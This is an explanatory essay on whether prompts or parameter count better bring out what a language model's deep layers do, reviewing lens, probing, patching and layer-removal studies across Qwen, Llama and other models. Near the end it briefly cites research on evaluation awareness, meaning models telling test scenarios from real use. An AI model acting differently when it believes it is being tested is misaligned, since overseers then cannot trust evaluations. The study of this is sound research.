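# Does prompting or parameter count do more to bring out what a language model's deep layers can do?

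## The question, its terms and how researchers look inside layers

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of layers, about 28 in a small current model and over 100 in some large ones. Training sets the numbers inside these layers, called parameters or weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. Someone who wants better answers can switch to a model with more parameters or write a better prompt.

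Some practitioners and researchers think the prompt deserves most of the credit. On their view a model's later layers can do more than they usually show, and a prompt that pins the task down brings this out better than extra parameters would. That is really four claims bundled together:

- the model has abilities that it does not show under an ordinary prompt (latent capability, as against the elicited capability that it does show);
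- these abilities lie in the deep layers, meaning the second half of the stack;
- a constraining prompt, one that states the task, the allowed answers, the format or what is forbidden, brings them out;
- the prompt does this more than parameter count does.

One can accept some of these claims without the others, and published work tends to support them one at a time. The claim that models have unused ability is the easiest to defend. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned counterpart. So few parameters can hardly hold a new skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the other weights. However, the paper used training rather than prompting, and its result doesn't address layers.

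*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the whole claim, though it measures only the models' answers and nothing inside the network. On 7.7% of benchmark problems, standard prompts hid what the larger models could do, leaving them behind the smaller ones. An instruction to be brief closed that gap and then put the larger models ahead. This is good evidence that a constraint can uncover ability, but the ability belonged to the larger models, so both prompt and size contributed.

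Zhao makes the boldest claim about layers, based on giving two instruction-tuned models of about 70 billion parameters both standard prompts and prompts full of expert vocabulary. From layer 60 onwards, the expert prompts raised the "effective intrinsic dimension" of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions over which they spread, by 60 to 100%. Zhao calls this "Deep Layer Expansion". Even if this result holds, a wider spread of activations does not necessarily mean a better answer, and the comparison cannot show the effect of parameter count because the two models are about the same size.

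Other findings also make deep layers seem a natural place to look. Zhang, Ding and colleagues, in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, split activations into separate features and found that the features tied to reasoning rise sharply in late layers. An older paper, *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, used contrasting prompts to push models towards the intuitive or the considered answer on trick questions, and its layer readings suggest that early layers favour the intuitive one. However, a body of work finds deep layers nearly redundant. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) argues that such findings often rest on narrow evaluations, and that mathematics, retrieval and knowledge-heavy reasoning may need those layers much more. Judging between these positions requires understanding what a layer does and how researchers find out.

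### What happens in one forward pass

The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long vector. Then the layers run in order. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token's position read from its own and earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

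$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{feed-forward}_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector as it enters layer $l$. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, write the same computation as four steps: normalise the vector and compute attention, add the result to the vector, normalise the sum and compute the feed-forward output, and add that output to the sum. The feed-forward part therefore works on a vector that already includes the attention output.

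Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so the stream at any point equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, bases much of its account on this decomposition. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which gives one score (a logit) per vocabulary item. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model emits one token, appends it to the text, and runs again.

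In a standard transformer, every layer runs on every token whatever the prompt, so a prompt cannot bring out deep layers by switching on idle ones. The weights also stay fixed. A prompt changes the vectors that enter the first layer and the information that attention can draw from earlier positions, and these in turn change the size and direction of each layer's update. If "bringing out the deep layers" means anything measurable, it means that their updates change or matter more for the answer.

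### Parameter count and depth

Developers add parameters to a model both by adding layers and by making layers wider. Among the seven open models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), parameter count and number of layers are only loosely related. The query heads in the table are the parallel units inside each attention part, and their number is a rough sign of width.

| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Deep half starts at layer |
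|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 12 | 15 |
| 3B | 36 | 16 | 19 |
| 7B | 28 | 28 | 15 |
| 14B | 48 | 40 | 25 |
| 32B | 64 | 40 | 33 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 41 |

The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so the nearly fivefold increase in parameters between them comes entirely from greater width. The 3B model is deeper than the 7B. From 14B to 32B, the number of attention heads stays the same while the number of layers rises from 48 to 64. Comparing the 1.5B and 7B models therefore can't show the effect of adding layers. Comparing the 7B and 32B models can't isolate that effect either, because both depth and width change.

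Parameter count is ambiguous for "mixture of experts" models, which use only a fraction of their weights on any one token. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) lists one such model, gpt-oss-120b, at 116.8 billion parameters in total and 5.1 billion active per token. Which number to treat as the model's size depends on what one wants to explain.

Raw layer numbers are also hard to compare because models differ in depth. Layer 20 is 71% of the way up a 28-layer model and 31% of the way up a 64-layer one. Researchers usually compare relative depth instead, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Zhao's layer 60 would be at 75% in an 80-layer model such as Qwen2.5-72B, and five of the seven models in the table have no layer 60. Relative depth is only a convention, though, and layers at the same relative depth may not do the same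 work in different models.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The simplest tool for looking inside is the logit lens, which an author writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual stream after some middle layer and applies the model's own output step to it, as though the stack ended there. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the formula for the probability of a token $X$ at layer $l$:

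$$P^{(l)}(X) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)_X$$

In this formula, $h^{(l)}$ is the stream after layer $l$ has added its update. The lens in effect sets all later updates to zero. No updates remain after the last layer, so the reading at that layer equals the model's real output.

Suppose a 28-layer model gets the text "The opposite of hot is", once by itself and once with "Answer with one word." in front. Researchers would apply the lens at the final "is" in both runs.

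| After layer | Top token, bare | Probability of "cold", bare | Top token, constrained | Probability of "cold", constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | is | under 0.01 | is | under 0.01 |
| 14 | the | under 0.01 | the | under 0.01 |
| 20 | warm | 0.06 | warm | 0.07 |
| 23 | cold | 0.38 | cold | 0.41 |
| 26 | not | 0.33 | cold | 0.78 |
| 28 | not | 0.29 | cold | 0.92 |

In the trajectories, "cold" was in the lead at layer 23 with or without the instruction, but without it the last few layers pushed "cold" down again. The outputs alone would suggest that the instruction gave the model the answer. Someone who believes that deep layers have latent ability would hope to find trajectories like these. Real trajectories can also change this late. In the 28-layer model in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (layers 0 to 27), the probability of the target word stays near zero through layer 21 and moves only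 after that.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tested the logit lens on several model families and found it unreliable. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token, much like the "is" at layer 7 above. Averaged across a lot of text, it also favoured some vocabulary items over others. This bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while by the same measure the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by 0.0068 bits.

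This happens because middle layers need not store information in the format that the output step expects. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, therefore restricts its lens readings to the last ten layers and treats them as a sign of what one can decode, without drawing causal conclusions. For the question here, the problem is worse than noise because it biases the readings. A tool that reads only output-ready information will find more of it near the output, in any model and under any prompt, so the tool itself may create some of the impression that "everything happens in the deep layers".

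Belrose and colleagues' repair is the tuned lens. For each layer they train a small translation, a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$, and apply the logit lens to the translated stream:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the translation so that the reading at each layer comes as close as possible to the model's final output. The resulting predictions are much less biased and make sense at earlier layers. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, its chat-tuned version, though its predictions were worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This helps researchers compare base and instruction-tuned models.

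The tuned lens is trained to anticipate the final answer, so it tends to do so even when reading earlier layers. Barez and colleagues warn that its translation can hide intermediate steps, and they report evidence that it skips over them more than the logit lens does. So the logit lens may place an answer at too late a layer, and the tuned lens at too early a layer. A statement such as "the model settles on its answer at layer 20" should always come with the name of the lens.

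### Probes, and why readable does not mean used

Both lenses are limited to next-token predictions. To ask whether a layer holds some other kind of information, such as whether a statement is true, researchers train a probe. They run many labelled inputs through the model, save the activations at one layer, and fit a small classifier, usually a linear one:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_l + b)$$

If the classifier does well on new inputs, the layer contained the information in a form that a simple function can extract. But a flexible enough classifier will score well on almost anything, so a sound study also trains the same classifier on random labels and counts only the difference between the two scores.

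*Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to identify which outside capabilities a user's request called for, before the model had produced any tokens. The probes classified each request on three axes (source, transformation and world effect) and got all three right on 94% of 920 test queries. The best layers were 14, 7 and 16, which are 44%, 22% and 50% of the way up, so none is in the deep half. Information about what a task demands can evidently be in place well before the deep layers, though another kind of information might peak elsewhere.

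A probe's poor performance is little evidence that a model lacks the information being probed for. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used probes at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 to predict which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. The best probe, at layer 24, reached 83.8%, while asking the model gave 87.8%. The model's answer must have drawn on something in its activations that the probes failed to extract.

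A strong probe has the opposite problem, which matters more for claims about latent ability. It can recover a great deal of information from the residual stream that never reaches the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to vision-language models and asked for a one-word reply on whether some object was there. Probes on the residual stream could then recover nearly everything else about the scene, including the colours and number of background objects. All of that could be called latent, but recovering it with a probe doesn't show that the model could use it.

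When researchers test for use directly, they often find that a probe can read information the model makes little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a true-or-false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, some of which also influenced the model's answers while others mattered only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of probe-only features and 1% for random ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found something similar for relations between a concept and its parent category. In Qwen3 14B, a probe could often read the relation reasonably well, but shifting the model's activations along the same directions only weakly changed its predictions. Two smaller Llama models scored fairly well on both tests.

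### Changing a layer to see what follows

To test whether an activation causes an output, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. The standard method is activation patching, which Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs each prompt once and saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the activation at a chosen layer and position with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Repeating this over all layers and positions maps where the difference travels through the model.

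Their own demonstration also shows how patching can correct a lens's reading. For the activation at layer 20 and the position of "Tower", the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Patching the same activation into the Colosseum prompt made the model answer "Paris".

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Suppose a constrained prompt works and a bare one fails. Copying activations from the constrained run into the bare run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the good answer. Copying the other way tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary for it. The two tests can give different answers. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one does nothing, while damaging either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings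 the behaviour back, and damaging only one has no effect.

Their guide contains a second warning, which is relevant to claims about deep layers. An activation copied at layer 60 already includes the effects of layers 1 to 59 in its original run. Copying the whole residual stream near the top of the stack into another run will nearly always carry the answer across, because the answer is nearly finished by then. Success at a deep layer therefore shows that the information had arrived there, but not which layers produced it. To credit the deep layers, researchers would have to patch those layers' updates separately from the stream they receive, or damage the updates and see how the output changes.

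Patching has other limits. A result holds for the difference between the prompts the experimenter chose, and may not carry over to others. When an experimenter disables one attention head, a backup head may take over part of its work (about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite), which makes the original head look less important than it was. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that the choice of metric and of corrupted prompt can change the conclusion. Interventions of this kind are still the only tools described here that can show a cause, but a probe or a lens can suggest where to intervene.

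### What "more than" could mean

Parameter count is measured in billions, but there is no unit for how much a prompt constrains a model, so no one can say how many extra parameters equal one added sentence of instruction. No tool for reading layers can remove this difficulty. Comparing prompting with parameter count requires measuring the effects of both on the same scale.

The obvious way to compare prompting with parameter count is by the accuracy each one gains. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small model scores 40% with a bare prompt and 60% with a constrained one, while a large model scores 65% and 70%. Constraining the small model's prompt gains 20 points. Moving to the large model gains 25 points with the bare prompt but only 10 with the constrained one, so the choice of prompt determines whether size appears to matter more. Real data can behave like this too, since *Brevity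 Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* describes a case in which the effect of an instruction depends on the size of the model.

Another way to compare prompting and parameter count is by share of variance, meaning how much of the spread in results across many models and prompts is associated with each. This uses all the data at once, but the shares depend on which models and prompts are sampled. Testing ten rewordings of one instruction on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters will make size look dominant, while testing very different prompts on three similar models will make prompting look dominant.

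The third candidate scale is effective depth, the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction, by some stated measure. Researchers can compare whether a new prompt or a larger model moves that layer further. This is the only one of the three scales that concerns layers, but it does not measure whether the answers improved.

Layer measurements also require access to a model's activations, so they come almost entirely from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders often lack even basic facts about closed models. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* records that the documentation it consulted for GPT-5.5 gives neither architecture nor parameter count. Many interfaces to closed models expose at most the 20 highest logits of the final output, as Fedzechkina and colleagues note, and nothing from the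 layers below. A developer can look inside its own model. Barez and colleagues describe one such case, in which a newer lens gave its most informative readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the depth. Other researchers can compare prompts on the strongest closed models only by the models' answers, and have to study layers in other models, most of them much smaller.

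## Do larger models use their deep layers differently?

Deeper models have more layers that build new features. In most measurements, though, small and large models switch from building features to refining them at roughly the same relative depth, so the share of layers doing each changes little. This counts somewhat against the idea that extra parameters bring out what the deep layers can do. It doesn't show that prompting does more, because almost none of the studies below varied the prompt.

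### What the second half of the stack does

Much of this research builds on *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025). They asked whether deeper models combine features in ways that shallow ones cannot, or only spread the same work over more layers. There was some reason to expect the former, because depth predicted performance across 132 base models from a public leaderboard, even after they controlled for other measures of scale. They measured layers mostly in Llama 3.1 70B, usually with ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

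Their simplest measure compares a layer's update $u_l$ with the residual stream $h_l$ that it enters:

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{u_l \cdot h_l}{\|u_l\|\,\|h_l\|}$$

A value near zero suggests that the layer is adding a direction the stream did not yet have. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing something already in the stream, and a positive value suggests that it is strengthening it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the value was near zero for the first layer and mostly positive for the next few. The remaining layers in the first half mostly erased. The sign flipped sharply around the middle, and the later layers mostly strengthened what was already there. At about the same point, updates also became much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

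The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the measure. If a layer erases one feature while writing another, the new feature doesn't show up in the number. Models may also pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions, in which case features overlap and a value near zero is only a rough sign that a layer is writing something new.

Csordás and colleagues therefore also skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the model's output just as much. They then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So the late layers seem to work on the current token, mostly independently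 of each other, and to produce little that later tokens can use. Logit lens readings also began to approach the final prediction about halfway through the layers, which fits this interpretation.

This work shows that the deep half of the model matters for the word it is about to produce, but that the layers in that half build little on one another. People sometimes wrongly cite it as showing that the deep half is idle.

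They compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of those layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best. They concluded that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one.

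I put less weight on this experiment than on the layer skipping. The best match may still be a poor one, and any new ability of the larger model would be in the part that the maps fail to predict. The experiment also compares only one pair of models.

### Effective depth from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues turned these measures into numbers that one can compare across models. They tested twelve models at four sizes of Qwen2.5, and defined effective depth in three ways:

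- the layer at which the cosine similarity, averaged over whole layers and their two parts, turns from negative to positive;
- the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit-lens reading and the final output (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) drops below half its maximum;
- the first layer at which the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five exceeds 0.3.

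To get a relative depth, they divide by the number of layers $L$, after adding one because they count layers from zero:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{ED + 1}{L}$$

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday description, the sign change comes at layer 16 in the instruction-tuned 1.5B model, so the ratio is 17/28, or 0.61. In the 32B model it comes at layer 43, which gives 44/64, or 0.69. The full set for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag looks like this:

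| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Layers | Layers up to the sign change | Layers after it | Ratio, cosine | Ratio, KL | Ratio, top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 17 | 11 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 18 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 28 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 44 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The comparison between 1.5B and 7B is the most useful because it isolates width. The extra width moved the sign change by only one layer, and not at all on GSM8K. So the growth from 17 working layers to 44 comes from adding layers, and parameters that only widen the layers contribute almost nothing.

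The cosine ratio is only loosely "stable", ranging from 0.58 to 0.69 with no clear trend. The two logit-lens ratios rise mildly with size, but most of the rise is between the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same depth, and the KL ratio falls again at 14B. A later crossing might mean only that wider models put their prediction into output-ready form later, not that they compute for longer.

A few entries are clearly unreliable. The KL measure puts the effective depth on GSM8K at layer 1, a ratio of 0.07, for a 1.5B model that DeepSeek trained on long written-out reasoning from its R1 model. The overlap measure gives 0.86 for the same model on the same problems. The cosine ratio for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 0.43 on GSM8K and 0.61 on both other datasets. A threshold on a bumpy curve can produce jumps like these. Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable, and differences of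 a few hundredths probably mean nothing.

The general pattern also holds for questions about tables. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) applied the same overlap threshold and found that most models' predictions stabilized 75 to 90% of the way through their layers. Fine-tuning on tables made little difference, and mixture-of-experts models behaved like ordinary ones of comparable capacity.

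Hu and colleagues also tested two things that might push computation deeper. One was training on long chains of thought. The 14B model that DeepSeek trained this way had cosine ratios of 0.56, 0.65 and 0.65 on the three datasets, compared with 0.58, 0.65 and 0.65 for its base model. Such models reason better, apparently because they write more tokens, each with its own pass through the stack, rather than because any single pass goes deeper.

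They also tested difficulty by comparing HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, and found no consistent increase. In their table, the sign change comes three to five layers later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in all four instruction-tuned models, but on the much harder AIME24 it comes slightly earlier than on GSM8K. The kind of text may therefore shift the measure a little, but difficulty itself does not seem to.

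### Why a low effective depth does not mean idle layers

Layers beyond a model's "effective depth" can still do something. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show this in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, where they use the same name for a different quantity, one divided by the average similarity between the residual streams at all pairs of layers. This would be 1 if the stream never changed and $L$ if the streams were all unrelated. Models of 7 billion parameters or more, with 32 to 64 layers, scored between 1.15 and 2.30.

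That looks like an enormous waste of layers, but most of it follows from addition. Suppose every layer wrote an equally large update, unrelated to all the others. The stream after layer $l$ would then consist of $l$ updates, and the stream after a later layer $m$ would contain all of those plus $m - l$ more. On the similarity measure they use, the two streams score $l/m$. Averaged over all pairs of layers this comes to $(L+1)/2L$, so the effective depth would be

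$$\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is below 2 for any number of layers. A model in which no layer repeated any other would still score less than 2.

Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below this reference by roughly 20 to 44%, mainly because their updates resemble each other. This shortfall reflects real redundancy, but far less than one would infer from the raw score. It differed between model families, at 40 to 41% for OLMo-2 and 23 to 28% for Pythia, for example. Within a family, it was roughly constant across model sizes, much like the ratios in Qwen2.5.

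### Easy and hard items

The null result on difficulty bears directly on the idea of unused depth. If models kept deep layers in reserve, hard problems ought to draw on them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by how much each layer $l$ influences later computation ($e_l$):

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

They computed the score for 20 problems at each difficulty level of a mathematics benchmark, and for 20 questions at each number of reasoning steps in a set of multi-step factual questions. It did not rise with difficulty in either dataset.

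Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that these tests were too coarse, because "difficult" was loosely defined and the measures averaged over many tokens, most of which are easy to predict even in the solution to a hard problem. They wrote family puzzles in which difficulty is the number of relations to combine, from 2 to 10, and the answer is always one token. In a two-step puzzle, for example, the model might read that Anna has a son called Ben and that Ben has a sister called Cleo, then complete "Therefore, Cleo is Anna's". They made 100 puzzles for each number of relations and applied the logit lens at the last token, in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

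In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at the same layer for easy and hard puzzles. In several of the larger ones (Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning), it began to emerge several layers earlier for easy puzzles. The number of layers can't fully explain this difference, because Qwen2.5-7B has fewer layers than the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The difference may partly reflect the smaller models' poor performance on puzzles of every length, since a model that can't solve easy puzzles has little chance to show that it solves them early.

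The researchers also changed one relation in a story and used activation patching to track how information about the change moved between tokens. In longer stories, this information generally moved to later tokens at an earlier layer. In longer stories with only sibling relations, it also reached the last token at an earlier layer, which left more layers to compute the answer, but this second effect disappeared when the relations were more varied.

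Fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the puzzles did make harder puzzles resolve in later layers, especially in the larger models, but the models lost their general language ability. Fine-tuning only the attention weights, through small add-on matrices, preserved that ability, but easy and hard puzzles then resolved at similar depths. So the architecture allows depth to adapt to difficulty, but handling ordinary text may leave few layers free for this. That would also explain why depth adapts so little in pretrained models.

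On ten-step puzzles, Phi-4-Reasoning's intermediate layers reached up to 50% accuracy under the lens, but its final layer reached only 10%. The final layer's top token was often a line of underscores, as in a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because they gave the puzzles as plain text, without the chat format used in the model's later training. The deep layers lost answers that were present in the middle layers, and a different prompt format might have preserved them, but the researchers did not test this.

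Variation between tokens is easier to see in ordinary text. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models of up to about 8 billion parameters and found a pattern they call "guess-then-refine". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of its final predictions. The model later replaced roughly 80% of those early guesses. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, articles and other determiners first became the top guess at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs took until nearly layer 20. When an answer needed three tokens, as "New York City" might, the first token took the most layers. In Pythia-6.9B it took about 27, compared with 20 and 12 for the next two.

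Gupta and colleagues also looked at questions with a fixed set of answers, such as A to D. The models collected the permitted answers among their top candidates within the first half of the stack and chose between them in the second half. A patching test supported this. The researchers copied activations from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in late ones. So a list of allowed answers in a prompt apparently takes effect before the deep half begins, leaving the deep half to choose among them. The tuned lens tends to anticipate final answers, but the patching result doesn't depend on it.

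These findings don't directly contradict the earlier null results, because the average over all tokens can stay stable even if easy tokens settle early and hard ones settle late. Evidence that pretrained models use more depth on harder *problems* is still limited.

### What happens when researchers remove layers

An older way to test what deep layers do is to delete them. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, using models such as Llama-2 that are now several generations old. They found the block of consecutive layers whose input and output were most similar in direction, removed it, and used a little fine-tuning to repair the damage. As they removed more layers, performance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. This drop came after they removed about 45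 to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

Larger and deeper models generally tolerated more layer removal. Gromov and colleagues guessed that smaller models may have had more training for their size, which leaves less redundancy, or that deeper models may have more layers to spare. Model families also differed widely. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models they tested both broke down sooner than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

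The paper's title became a slogan, but its last experiments already limited the conclusion. Removing any layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag. The model's error in predicting ordinary text also grew steadily as more layers were removed, even where its exam score did not change.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* removed layers at different depths from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then tested each model on the same MMLU questions with different scoring methods. When the models were scored by the likelihood of the given answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also substantially hurt performance.

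Likelihood scoring constrains a model about as tightly as possible, because the model only ranks a few given answers and can't go off topic or use the wrong format. The deep layers mattered least under likelihood scoring. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that constraining the task makes a model use its deep layers more. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, since generation also requires several tokens in sequence.

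The effect of removing layers also depended on the task. For Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, removing early layers lowered the score by up to 30 percentage points, while removing middle or late ones barely changed it. HellaSwag scores fell immediately in the older study, but there the researchers removed whole blocks from a different model. Looking up a value in a list depended almost entirely on the first few layers. On GSM8K, by contrast, removing certain middle and deep layers of Qwen3-8B lowered the score by more than 50 points in the worst cases. The last layer was one of these critical layers, and deleting a single attention head there could lower the score by about 60 points. The paper treats these as reasoning heads, but they might equally be heads that the model needs to write out any answer properly, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

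Two of its experiments did vary the prompt. In one, Qwen3-8B scored higher on GSM8K with four worked examples than with one, but its accuracy still collapsed when the researchers removed particular layers, and the pattern across layers looked similar. In the other, adding relevant evidence to a question improved Llama-3.1-8B's answers and made the model more robust to the removal of layers, especially middle and deep ones, so it depended less on its deep layers.

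### What extra layers buy

If most added layers do the same kind of work, why do deeper models perform better at all? Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, give a quantitative answer. They split a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, into parts that depend on width $w$, number of layers $L$ and amount of training data $D$:

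$$\text{loss} = \frac{a}{w^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{L^{\beta}} + \frac{c}{D^{\gamma}} + \text{loss}_0$$

Here $\text{loss}_0$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. They fitted this formula to about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a set of training runs at many model sizes, and got $\beta = 1.2 \pm 0.3$. Because this is close to 1, the depth-dependent part of the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Going from 32 to 64 layers would about halve that part, and halving it again would take another 64 layers.

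Their explanation is averaging. If each middle layer makes a rough, independent estimate of the same correction, the error of the average of $L$ estimates shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss shrinks as $1/L$. The residual streams of Pythia models looked compatible with this explanation. For 99.6% of tokens in the 410-million-parameter model, the middle layers each turned the stream by a similar small angle, and across model sizes that angle shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Successive turns were also nearly unrelated in direction, which is hard to reconcile with layers moving the stream along one smooth path.

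Liu and colleagues then trained small networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network's layers had unrelated weights, the exponent was near 1 and the updates resembled those in language models. When all its layers shared the same weights, the exponent rose to about 3 once training had converged. These results make averaging the more likely explanation, although Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern. A loss averaged over all text also shows little about rare tokens that need many sequential steps, and those tokens could determine whether a model solves a puzzle.

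The share of useful layers may also show diminishing returns. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) counted a layer as useful if replacing it with its best linear approximation noticeably harmed the model. The useful share fell from 0.75 in a 12-layer model to 0.53 in a 32-layer one, although the number of useful layers rose from about 9 to about 17. These models were shallower than most in Qwen2.5, and the test was stricter, since a layer that only strengthens existing features may be easy to replace with a linear one.

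### What size changes and what it leaves alone

Some properties of the deep layers barely change with model size. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the distances between a prompt's token vectors resemble distances in a tree, as one might expect if a layer organises its material hierarchically. Lower scores mean more tree-like distances. Going from 1.5B to 7B parameters changed the final-layer median by only -0.029 in the ordinary Qwen2.5 models and +0.035 in the mathematical ones. Some shifts within these pooled figures were larger, up to +0.093 for the mathematical models on programming tasks.

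Depth within a model mattered far more than model size. In Qwen2.5-7B the median was about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 at the end. Different model families of about 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.429 to 0.633. The content of the prompt also mattered. In Qwen2.5-7B's final layer, the median ranged from 0.55 for mathematics problems to 0.68 for programming tasks, a spread about four times the pooled effect of size. This is one of the few cases where prompt and size can be compared on the same scale and the prompt changes a deep layer more. But the prompts differed in subject, not in how tightly they constrained the answer, and nobody has shown that a more tree-like layer gives better answers.

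Some properties do shift in relative depth with model size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked in existing models for the layer at which a simple probe could best tell a test scenario from real use. In Qwen2.5 this layer was at a relative depth of 0.96 in the 1.5B model, 0.56 in the 7B and 0.03 in the 32B. I doubt that this contradicts the stretched-copy picture, although it appears to. Manek reads the stream before each layer's attention, and in the 14B model the best layer was the first, where the stream holds only the token vectors. The probe there must have been separating the two kinds of text by their vocabulary, not by anything the model had computed. The result is a reason not to assume that every feature keeps its relative depth, but it is weak evidence about where larger models do their computation.

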